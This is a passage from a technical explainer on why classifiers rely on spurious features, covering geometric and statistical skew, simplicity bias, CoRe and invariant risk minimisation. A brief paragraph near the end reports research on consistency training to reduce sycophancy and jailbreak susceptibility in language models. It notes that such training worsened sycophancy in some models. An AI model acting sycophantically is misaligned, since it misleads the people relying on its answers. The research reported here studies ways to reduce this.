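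With real images, however, classifiers do rely on the nuisance feature. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 50,000 random features of each image plus one artificial "background" value. They reversed the link between background and label at test time, and accuracy was lower when the link had been stronger in training.

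### Geometric skew

Some cows are harder to recognise than others, which the four-point dataset leaves out. Suppose the core feature is 4 for a clearly visible cow and 1 for a partly hidden one, with the signs reversed for camels. Style is $2$ or $-2$ and usually has the same sign as the label. Partly hidden animals are rare, and none happen to appear in the few pictures with an unusual background.

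The two conditions that matter are now

$$
w + 2v \ge 1 \quad\text{(hidden, usual background)}, \qquad 4w - 2v \ge 1 \quad\text{(clear, unusual background)}.
$$

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs $w = 1$. The smallest solution is $w = 0.4$ and $v = 0.3$, which has a sum of squares of 0.25, compared with 1 for the core-only classifier. It classifies every training picture correctly, but it gives a hidden cow on sand a score of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and so labels it a camel. A single training picture of a hidden cow on sand would have prevented this error, because $w$ would then have to be at least 1, and the smallest solution would be $w = 1$ and $v = 0$.

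Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let the minority be the training examples whose style contradicts the label. Geometric skew means that separating the minority with core features alone takes much smaller weights than separating the whole training set. If $r$ is the ratio of the two weight norms (1/4 in the example above), their theorem, without its correction terms and with style coded as $\pm 1$, is

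$$
1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.
$$

When $r$ is close to 0, the style weight is at least about 1. Reversing a picture's style then lowers its score by about 2, which is enough to misclassify any picture that had a score of 1. When $r$ is close to 1, the style weight is close to 0. For values in between, the bounds are loose, and the lower bound is positive only when $r$ is below 1/4.

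The argument depends on larger datasets needing larger weights. The paper confirms this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but doesn't establish why. It suggests that larger samples may contain more of the rare, hard examples.

The effect also appears outside image recognition. Nagarajan and colleagues selected training examples from an obesity dataset so that using public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A linear classifier trained on these examples was right for 99.5% of the test cases where transport matched the label and 57.2% of those where it didn't. When they trained the classifier on the original data, in which transport use and the label were almost unrelated, it was right on every test case.

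In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that colour was uncorrelated with the label, making nearly all of them blue and about 20 of 18,000 green. When every test picture was green, a deep network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels, which gives a copy of the picture if the tint is blue and a negative if it is green. A network can use this difference to classify almost all of the training data, but doing so leads to errors on green pictures. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green.

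More data from the same source can reduce geometric skew by adding hard minority examples, but the majority group also grows and will usually still contain the hardest cases. Collecting minority examples directly is more efficient. Copying existing minority examples doesn't help, because copies don't change the maximum-margin classifier.

### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent can take extremely long to reach the maximum-margin solution. Return to the four points with $B = 1$. Nagarajan and colleagues use the loss $\exp(-\text{score})$, where the score is positive if the prediction is right, because it behaves much like the logistic loss and is easier to solve. The majority examples have the score $w+v$ and the minority examples $w-v$. Starting from zero weights, with infinitely small steps, the scores after training time $t$ are

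$$
w + v = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w - v = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).
$$

For $p = 0.9$, this gives:

| Training time $t$ | Core weight $w$ | Style weight $v$ | Ratio $v/w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The style weight rises throughout training towards $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.10$. Its ratio to the core weight shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic in training time, so the ratio would take a training time of about $10^{48}$ to reach 0.01.

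The style weight comes from the start of training, when all examples have the same loss. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average of the inputs times their labels, which is $1$ for core and $2p-1 = 0.8$ for style. Later steps could correct this, but they shrink as the loss on every example approaches zero.

The classifier still gets all four points right because $w$ is larger than $v$. Similarly, Li proves that in logistic regression with a ridge penalty and a perfect core input, the style weight is positive but smaller than the core weight, so the error is zero even if the link between style and label reverses. The classifier makes a mistake only if the style feature becomes stronger than it was in training or the core feature becomes weaker. After a training time of 1,000, the wrong background would have to be about six times as strong as in the training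 data to cause a mistake.

To test statistical skew in networks without geometric skew in the data, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each digit image, one with a style value that matched the label and one with the opposite value. For a second dataset, they duplicated the matching examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. The network trained on the second dataset lost more accuracy when style shifted than the one trained on the first. A similar experiment with coloured lines on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. But even the network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 data was not completely robust, so statistical and geometric skew can't be the whole explanation.

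Unlike geometric skew, statistical skew goes away if we repeat the minority examples until they equal the majority in number, but this requires knowing which examples are in the minority. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, doesn't require this, and the paper recommends it because it speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin solution. The penalty has to be weak, because a very strong one keeps the weights near zero, where they stay close to their proportions after the first step, with 0.8 on style for every 1 on core.

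### Why larger models can do worse on minority examples

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which one it finds. In the closing dialogue of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the risk with a regression that has $n$ examples and $2n$ inputs:

$$
Y \leftarrow 10^6\, X_1\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow 10^6\, Y\alpha_2^{\top} e,
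$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have length 1 and $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ takes weights of length $10^6$. Predicting it from its effect $X_2$ takes weights of length $10^{-6}$ in the first environment and $10^{-7}$ in the second. Standard procedures for such problems find the solution with the smallest weights, so one of the students in the dialogue concludes that they would use the effect.

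That is correct within either environment, but no single set of weights on $X_2$ fits both, so fitting the pooled data exactly also requires $X_1$. The example also depends on the units, since measuring $X_1$ in units $10^{15}$ times smaller would mean that using the cause takes smaller weights than using the effect.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured how model size affects error on two image datasets. In the first, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and hair colour is correlated with gender. In the second, Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against a matching background. They computed the error separately for each subgroup, meaning each combination of label and nuisance feature, and reported the highest.

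With ordinary pooled training, the worst subgroup had a high error at every model size. Size mattered when the examples were reweighted so that all subgroups counted equally. On the hair-colour task, the smallest network then had a worst-subgroup error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-subgroup error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

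Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model must memorise. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures are in the minority and that the core feature is misleading in 10% of pictures. To reach zero training error, a model that uses the core feature has to memorise about 100 pictures, while a model that uses style has to memorise only the 50 minority pictures. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, so the solution with the smallest weights uses style. They prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise inputs, though the theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example.

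Reweighting can't fix this in a linear model that fits the data perfectly, because the maximum-margin classifier is the same with and without the weights. Throwing away majority examples helps. If we keep only 50 majority pictures in the example above, a model that uses the core feature has to memorise about 10 pictures, while one that uses the style feature still has to memorise 50. In the hair-colour task, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-subgroup error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data. The two networks had about the same average error.

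### A preference for simple features

Core and style have so far been equally easy to compute, but in a photograph, recognising a green background may take a much simpler function than recognising the shape of a cow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs only one threshold is therefore simpler than one whose values alternate between the classes in several bands.

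One experiment trained networks on pairs of stacked images, with the digit 0 always above a car and the digit 1 always above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles didn't change it, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the vehicles.

The networks also relied only on the simple feature on artificial data where it allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. In Li's model, by contrast, style is favored because it is the more accurate input. Neither combining the predictions of several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem on these datasets.

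Earlier evidence for simplicity bias, the preference for simple features, came from semi-synthetic datasets built for the purpose. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and gives a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm when the data contain no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one subgroup of a balanced dataset simply because that subgroup is harder for it to learn.

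If a simple nuisance feature and a complex core feature both predict the label perfectly, more data from the same source can't correct a model that relies on the nuisance feature, because that feature gives the right label in every example. The training data need pictures where the two features indicate different labels, such as a digit 0 above a truck.

### Large pretrained models

These theories cover linear classifiers and small networks, and most of the experiments date from 2020. Companies now train far larger models on much more varied data, which should include more unusual combinations, such as cows on beaches. But models that handle both images and text still sometimes report objects that are missing from an image. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* names the frequent pairing of objects with particular backgrounds in the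 training data as one important cause.

Scaling up data and models doesn't seem to be enough to stop them relying on nuisance features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares the design choices of 194 models with their performance on the worst subgroup. It notes that data and model size predict average accuracy, but concludes that scaling is not enough to remove bias. This fits the older finding that average and worst-subgroup error can move in different directions, although memorisation need not be the reason in models trained on so much data.

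Adding examples that break the correlation helps here too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved performance on spurious patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered overall performance. Someone also has to find the correlations first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most search methods look for subsets of the data where a model does badly on a defined classification task, so they don't cover tasks where there is no clear way to score the model's answers.

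## How does grouping examples of the same object remove style from the prediction?

Conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), the method of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, penalises any difference between the scores of pictures that show the same object, whatever caused the difference. The user therefore has to know only which pictures show the same object, whereas adding pictures to break a spurious correlation works only if the user knows which correlation to break. The information CoRe requires is often already available, since hospitals know which scans belong to one patient and neighbouring frames of a video usually show the same things.

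### The estimator

CoRe adds a penalty to the average training loss, written $\hat R(\theta)$ here:

$$
\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{core}}(\lambda) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\hat R(\theta) + \lambda\,\hat C_\theta\big],
\qquad
\hat C_\theta = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_m}{m}.
$$

$V_j$ is the variance of the predictions within the $j$-th of the $m$ groups. For a group of $k$ examples with predictions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and average prediction $\bar f$, it is

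$$
V = \frac{(f_1-\bar f)^2 + \dots + (f_k-\bar f)^2}{k}.
$$

For classifiers, the prediction in this formula is usually the score before the model turns it into a probability.

The penalty is an average over all groups, to which a group of one contributes zero and a pair with predictions $f$ and $f'$ contributes $(f-f')^2/4$. If every group has only one picture, the penalty is zero and CoRe is the same as pooled training. With 50 pairs among 20,000 pictures, the average runs over 19,950 groups, so it is about 400 times smaller than the average over the pairs alone. A value of $\lambda$ that works well on one dataset may therefore be far too small on another.

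One variant penalises the variance of the loss within a group instead of the variance of the predicted score. The two can differ a lot. For example, if a model gives two pictures of a cow the scores 5 and 10, both predictions are right and confident, with log losses of 0.007 and 0.00005, so the variance of the loss is almost zero, while the variance of the score is 6.25. Either penalty can also use the standard deviation instead of the variance. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried all four combinations on a small set of photographs of faces and got test errors between 15.1% and 15.6%, compared with 18.1% for pooled training. The differences between the four were not statistically significant, and most of their other experiments use the variance of the score.

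### Variation within groups and between groups

The total variance of the predictions has two parts:

$$
\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\theta(X)\big) = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_\theta(X)\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f_\theta(X)\mid Y,\mathrm{ID}]\big)}_{\text{between groups}} .
$$

Within-group variation is the variation between pictures of the same animal. Between-group variation includes the difference between cows and camels, which a classifier needs. CoRe penalises only within-group variation, while a ridge penalty shrinks all the weights and so reduces both.

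A small example shows the effect. Let the label $Y$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature is $C = Y + U$, where $U$ is noise with variance 1 that belongs to the individual and is the same in all its pictures. The style feature is $S = 2Y + V$, where $V$ is noise with variance 1 that differs from picture to picture. The model predicts $aC + bS$, and we use the squared loss. The expected loss is then $(1-a-2b)^2 + a^2 + b^2$. Within a group only $V$ varies, so the within-group variance is $b^2$, and with unlimited data CoRe minimises

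$$
(1-a-2b)^2 + a^2 + (1+\lambda)\,b^2 .
$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $b = 1/(\lambda+3)$ and $a = (\lambda+1)/(2\lambda+6)$. The last column of the table shows the loss when the link between style and label reverses, so that $S = -2Y + V$.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Core weight $a$ | Style weight $b$ | Loss in training conditions | Loss after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
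| 9 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the reversal, the pooled rule does worse than a model that always predicts 0, which has a loss of 1. The penalty fixes this, but it triples the loss in training conditions, where style was the better clue. Because $1/(\lambda+3)$ is above zero for every finite $\lambda$, a strong enough style shift can still make the loss arbitrarily large.

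Replacing the CoRe penalty with a ridge penalty, $\gamma(a^2+b^2)$, gives $b = 2a$ for every $\gamma$. The ridge penalty shrinks the model's predictions, but the model's reliance on style relative to core does not change. Its loss after the reversal is $(1+3a)^2 + 5a^2$, which is always above 1. The within-group variance stays at 15% of the between-group variance, whereas CoRe with $\lambda = 9$ lowers this ratio to about 1%.

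Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found the same pattern in a network trained on faces. A stronger ridge penalty reduced both kinds of variance without lowering the ratio, while a stronger CoRe penalty lowered it. They also suggest comparing the CoRe penalty for a pooled model and a CoRe model on held-out data, since a large gap indicates that the pooled model uses style. In one of their small datasets, the penalty was 18.9 for the pooled model and 0.7 for the CoRe model. The ratio is probably the better measure, because doubling all of a model's scores quadruples the penalty but doesn't change the ratio.

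### Enough grouped pictures remove style completely

The first half of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's Theorem 1 gives the pooled estimator an infinite worst-case loss under arbitrarily strong style shifts. The second half concerns CoRe with an infinite penalty weight. As the number of examples grows,

$$
L_\infty(\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{core}}) \;\to\; \inf_\theta L_\infty(\theta)
$$

in probability, so CoRe gets as close as we like to the lowest worst-case loss that any logistic regression can achieve. As before, $X = k_x(X^{\mathrm{core}}) + WX^{\mathrm{style}}$ with $q$ style features, and label and individual completely determine the core features.

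Take two pictures $x$ and $x'$ from one group, with style features $s$ and $s'$. They have the same core features, so the core part cancels when we subtract one picture from the other:

$$
x - x' = W(s-s').
$$

An infinite penalty allows no variation within a group, so the two scores must be equal, which means $(s-s')^t\, W^t\theta = 0$. The $q$ entries of $W^t\theta$ are the model's style weights, so each difference $s-s'$ gives one linear equation in $q$ unknowns. A group of $k$ pictures gives $k-1$ equations, and all the groups together give $c = n-m$, the number of grouped examples. Since style varies continuously in every direction, the equations are independent with probability 1 until there are $q$ of them, at which point the only solution is $W^t\theta = 0$.

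The penalty doesn't exclude any style-free model, because any $\theta$ with $W^t\theta = 0$ satisfies all the equations, so CoRe is ERM over the style-free models. A style-free model's score doesn't change when style shifts, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary risk, while every other model has an infinite worst-case loss. The lowest $L_\infty$ is therefore the lowest risk of any style-free model, and CoRe's worst-case loss approaches it as the sample grows.

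The number of grouped examples needed depends on the number of style features, not the number of pixels. If only brightness, tint and background shade can vary, three pairs of pictures, or one group of four, are enough. With two pairs, the predictor can still depend on one direction of style. The argument about pooled training then applies to that direction, and the worst-case loss is infinite again.

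The theorem doesn't cover models in which style acts nonlinearly, but Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give an artificial example of one. The data are points in a plane, the core feature is the distance from the origin, and the style feature is the angle. With 20,000 points, 500 of them grouped, the pooled classifier's error is about 58% after the angles shift. CoRe finds a circular boundary, and its error is near zero. In their linear example, where a shift in style raises the pooled error to 51%, CoRe's error is also near zero.

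### Results on images

The four experiments in the table use real or drawn images and five-layer convolutional networks. In each, a style feature predicts the label in training, and the shifted test set breaks or reverses that link.

| Task | Style feature | Grouped examples | Pooled error, same conditions / shifted | CoRe error, same conditions / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | image quality | 5,000 of 20,000 | 2% / 65% | 13% / 28% |
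| Man or woman | glasses | 500 of 16,982 | 2.0% / 38.5% | 5.9% / 24.1% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | movement | 50 of 20,000 | 3% / 41% | 4% / 9% |
| Elephant or horse | colour | 250 of 1,850 | 24% / 52% | 30% / 30% |

In the image-quality experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the photographs of people with glasses more strongly than the others. People can hardly see the difference, but the pooled network learned it. Each group consisted of photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and the method received no indication that quality mattered. CoRe more than halved the error on the shifted photographs. It also raised the error under training conditions from 2% to 13%, which is a serious drawback if image quality never changes.

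CoRe worked best on the stick figures. Height is the core feature that distinguishes adults from children, but in the training pictures the children also move more. Adding fifty pairs that show the same figure in slightly different postures cut the error from 41% to 9% on a test set where adults make large movements too. Five hundred or two thousand grouped examples gave similar results, while with twenty the error varied widely between training runs. This matches the theorem, in which more groups make no difference once they cover all the style directions, and a drawn figure has few ways to vary.

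Photographs of real people vary in many ways, which may be why the gains on faces were smaller. In the gender experiment, the training set contained mostly men with glasses and women without, and the test set reversed this association. The estimator can learn from a group that glasses are irrelevant only if the same person appears both with and without them, and this training set can't have contained many such people.

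CoRe's error also depended on which people were in the groups. When the share of men in the grouped examples went from half to all, its error rose from 24.1% to 35.7% on the shifted test set and from 5.9% to 10.1% under training conditions. The pooled error on the shifted set also rose, from 38.5% to 49.4%. Pooled training ignores the groups, so part of the increase in error must come from the change in the photographs themselves.

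The networks were small even for their time, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the gender experiment with a logistic regression on features from Inception V3, a larger network already trained on other images. With these features, the pooled error on the shifted set fell to 30.3%, and CoRe, which uses the groups, lowered it further to 21.7%.

In one experiment with no deliberate shift, each of five training sets contained about 290 photographs of only ten people. Accidental correlations were therefore likely. For example, the people who wore glasses might happen to stand in front of darker backgrounds. The pooled networks had test errors between 18% and 26%, and CoRe lowered them to between 15% and 21%. More data from the same source would also reduce the errors caused by these accidental correlations, unlike the errors in the table.

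### Grouping and data augmentation

The usual way to make a model ignore a known style feature is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures and pools them with the originals. In the image-quality experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen copied 5,000 photographs of people with glasses, changing only the compression. Pooled training on the enlarged dataset did about as badly as before. CoRe grouped each photograph with its copy and had an error of 13% on the shifted test set, compared with 28% when it grouped different photographs of the same person.

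Pooling failed because every added copy was strongly compressed and showed a person with glasses, so strong compression was still a perfect sign of glasses. CoRe instead used the copies to compute a penalty that grew whenever a change in compression changed the score, even though all the pairs had the same label.

The regression example above makes this precise. Suppose we add an equal number of copies.

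- If their style follows the same rule, $S = 2Y + V$, the pooled style weight stays at 0.33.
- If their style has nothing to do with the label, $S = V$, the weight falls to 0.20.
- If their style has the opposite link, $S = -2Y + V$, the weight is zero.

Pooling can therefore remove the style feature only if whoever makes the copies knows the correlation and cancels it exactly. With CoRe, copies of the first kind are enough if the penalty is strong.

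The elephant experiment had the same structure. The added pictures were greyscale copies of elephant pictures. Elephants are already nearly grey, so pooling the copies strengthened the link between grey and elephants. The pooled network's error rose to 52% when the test elephants were reddish-brown and the horses grey. CoRe grouped each copy with its original, and its error was about 30% whatever the colours. In this experiment and the one on image quality, the variation within a pair was much smaller than the later shift. A small difference is enough to find a direction in a linear model, but a network could respond to strong colours in ways that don't show up with weak ones, so the result on elephants was not guaranteed.

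Augmentation works when the altered feature is unrelated to the label, and grouping then saves data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen added 200 rotated copies to 10,000 handwritten digits. On rotated test digits, the error was 22% with pooled training and 10% with CoRe, and pooled training needed many more copies to do as well. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) showed that for linear regression, penalising differences between a picture and its copy uses data more efficiently than pooling. Yang, Dong and colleagues found the same in experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

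### Style that never varies within a group

CoRe can penalise only variation within a group. In the regression example, the two pictures in a pair have the same label, so the useful part of the style feature, $2Y$, is the same in both. The method works only because the noise $V$ differs between them. If someone takes all the pictures of each animal on the same afternoon in the same place, $V$ doesn't differ either, the penalty is zero, and CoRe gives the pooled solution.

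Intermediate cases need a larger penalty weight. If only 1% of the variance of $V$ lies within groups and the rest between individuals, the penalty is $0.01\,\lambda b^2$, and $\lambda$ has to be 900 to have the effect that 9 had before.

With several style features, removing one can make the model rely more on another. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie et al., 2025) tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the type of car. It trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, and penalised differences in score within 256 pairs, as CoRe does. When the pairs differed only in background, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 85.7% on data where the background's correlation with the label had changed. But accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1% on data where the object's correlation had changed, apparently because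 the classifier now relied more on the object.

Using both kinds of pair gave the best protection. Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of label, background and object. This accuracy was 20.4% for pooled training, 52.9% with pairs that differed in background, 42.6% with pairs that differed in the object, and 68.3% with 128 pairs of each kind. So people using CoRe have to make sure that the style features vary within the groups, even though they don't have to name those features.

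### Core features that vary within a group

CoRe has the opposite problem when pictures of the same object differ in their core features, because it treats those differences as style. For example, a cow may be fully visible in one picture and half hidden in the next, or a tumour may have grown between two scans of the same patient.

If half of the variance of $U$ in the regression example belongs to the individual and half differs between pictures, the penalty becomes $\lambda(b^2 + 0.5a^2)$. With $\lambda = 9$, the loss after the reversal is then 1.32 instead of 0.74. With an infinite penalty, both weights are zero, so the model always predicts 0 and has a loss of 1. No value of $\lambda$ brings the loss after the reversal below 1, although the rule that uses only the core feature would still have a loss of 0.5.

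Grouping different individuals with the same label is an extreme case, because it treats everything that distinguishes one cow from another as style. In the regression example, the penalty becomes $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$, which is a ridge penalty. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried such a grouping in the gender experiment and saw no improvement over pooled training on the shifted test set. In another experiment, where brightness was the style feature, they grouped photographs of different people with the same label, and most of CoRe's advantage disappeared.

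Even carefully matched pairs differ in more than style. If a camera adds a little random noise to every pixel, the difference between two pictures no longer lies only in the style directions. With as many grouped examples as pixels, an infinite penalty would force all the weights to zero. The theorem's infinite penalty is safe only under its assumption that nothing except style varies within a group.

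Bai and colleagues derive a bound on the loss of a linear classifier with a finite penalty and noisy pairs. Two of its terms pull the penalty weight in opposite directions, and their sum is

$$
\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}\,\|w^*\|^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{8\lambda\,(g+\sigma^2)},
$$

where $w^*$ is the best style-free classifier, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the pairs, $\rho$ is the size of the style shift, and $g$ measures how much the pairs vary in the style direction they cover least. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the harm from the shift but also penalises the core features. At the value of $\lambda$ that minimises this sum, it equals $\rho\sigma\|w^*\|/(2\sqrt{g+\sigma^2})$. More pairs of the same quality don't reduce this amount, but less noise does, and so does more variation in the neglected direction. The bound also contains a term for chance variation in a finite set of pairs. It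 depends on $\lambda$ too, and it tends to shrink as the number of pairs grows.

Their own method, GRIT, instead finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most, removes these from the features entirely, and then trains without a penalty. Small random differences in the other directions are therefore not penalised, but someone has to choose how many directions to remove. On digits with two artificial colour cues and 4,096 noisy pairs, GRIT classified 80.0% of test examples correctly after both cues reversed, compared with 71.4% for the penalty method. With few pairs, the two methods had similar accuracy.

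In their main comparison, Bai and colleagues also tested a CoRe-type penalty on more recent features. On coloured digits, the penalty used 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours and raised test accuracy from 17.0% with pooled training to 57.2%, while GRIT reached 67.9%. On bird photographs with land and water backgrounds, it used 240 pairs and raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 52.7% to 66.8%, while GRIT reached 70.1%. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in both cases. However, Bai and colleagues made the pairs artificially so that only the colour or the background differed, and pairs from ordinary photographs would be noisier.

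### Later consistency penalties

Many later methods also penalise a model for treating inputs differently when they should get the same answer, which researchers usually call consistency training. The methods differ in what they compare. CoRe compares scores, so *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) classifies it as logit matching. ReLIC, a method for learning representations, compares probabilities, and MatchDG compares features inside the network. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) corrects the direction of each training step using a small set of pairs that differ only in the nuisance feature.

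CoRe needs the groups in advance. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) proposes MatchDG for data that come from several known domains but have no object identifiers. MatchDG searches the other domains for pictures that probably share the same underlying object and trains the network to represent them alike. On two sets of simple images, the true match was among its ten best candidates more than half of the time. The paper also shows that matching by class is not enough. A representation can have the same distribution in every domain within each class and still fail in a new domain, because the differences between objects of the same class matter too.

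One version of the penalty, adversarial logit pairing, compares the model's score for a picture with its score for an adversarially altered copy. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that this is equivalent to CoRe with squared differences, and that it had mixed results when tested as a defence against adversarial attacks. An attacker can look for new alterations that the training pairs don't contain, whereas backgrounds don't change in response to the model.

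A consistency penalty can do harm when the difference between two versions of an input should change the answer. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) gives the example of a system that tracks a conversation. If a name in the input is replaced, the correct output must contain the new name, so training the model to treat both versions alike makes it worse at the task. CoRe avoids the most obvious form of this mistake because it groups only examples with the same label.

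*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models by training Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question or text meant to get around its refusals. Matching the model's answers and matching its internal activations each made it less susceptible to such cues. The training data are the model's own responses, so they can't become outdated, but nothing in the method checks that they are right. In CoRe the labels provide this check, since a model that gives every picture the same score has no penalty but a high loss. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent, cites an experiment where such training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to study it.

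## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

While CoRe compares pictures of the same object, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, compares environments.

### One classifier for every environment

Write $w\circ\Phi$ for a model that consists of a representation $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$. IRM looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

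$$
\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}},
$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. Without the constraint, this is pooled training with every environment counted equally. The constraint means that if we keep the representation and retrain the classifier on one environment alone, the risk in that environment doesn't fall.

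Consider all the inputs to which the representation gives the same value $h$. The classifier has to make the same prediction for all of them, and under the squared loss or the log loss the best prediction is their average label. (For a label coded 0 or 1, this is the probability of a 1.) A single classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ only if

$$
E\big[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h\big] = E\big[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h\big]
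$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay by one of IRM's inventors, writes the condition for the log loss as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$. In words, once we know the features, knowing the environment tells us nothing more about the label.

In the example with two countries, a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. If the representation is the background colour, no single classifier is optimal in both countries. A representation of body shape satisfies the condition if each shape indicates a cow equally often in both. But a representation that gives every picture the same value also satisfies it, because half of the pictures show cows in either country. IRM therefore also minimises the risk, which favours the most useful representation that satisfies the condition.

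### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking each representation requires finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1, starting from linear classifiers and the squared loss. They first replace the constraint with a penalty $\lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e)$, where $D$ measures how far the classifier $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, given the representation $\Phi$.

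An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the optimal classifier,

$$
D_{\mathrm{dist}} = \|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2, \qquad
w^e_\Phi = E\big[\Phi\Phi^{\top}\big]^{-1}E\big[\Phi Y\big],
$$

where $\Phi$ is short for $\Phi(X^e)$. It fails on the regression example from before, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w=(1,0)$, which uses only $X_1$. The representation we want has $c=0$. In the environment with variance $s=10$, least squares gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/11 and $X_2$ a weight of 10/11, so the optimal classifier is $(1/11,\ 10/(11c))$. Its second entry grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero.

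| $c$ | Distance penalty $D_{\mathrm{dist}}$ | Normal-equation penalty $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance penalty rises as $c$ approaches its correct value of zero and disappears only when $c$ is exactly zero, so gradient descent would move $c$ the wrong way. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even strong regularisation of the least-squares fit doesn't solve this.

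The cause of the problem is the matrix inverse. Multiplying $w - w^e_\Phi$ by $E[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ removes it and gives

$$
D_{\mathrm{lin}} = \big\| E[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\,w - E[\Phi Y] \big\|^2 .
$$

This measures how badly $w$ violates the normal equations, the equations a least-squares solution satisfies. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2s^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c=0$.

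$D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ can still shrink without the model becoming any more invariant. If we halve every feature and double the classifier's weights, the predictions stay the same but $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ falls to a quarter of its value, and repeating this makes the penalty as small as we like. To prevent this, IRMv1 fixes the classifier in advance and trains only the representation. The model can still make the same predictions, because the representation can absorb any rescaling.

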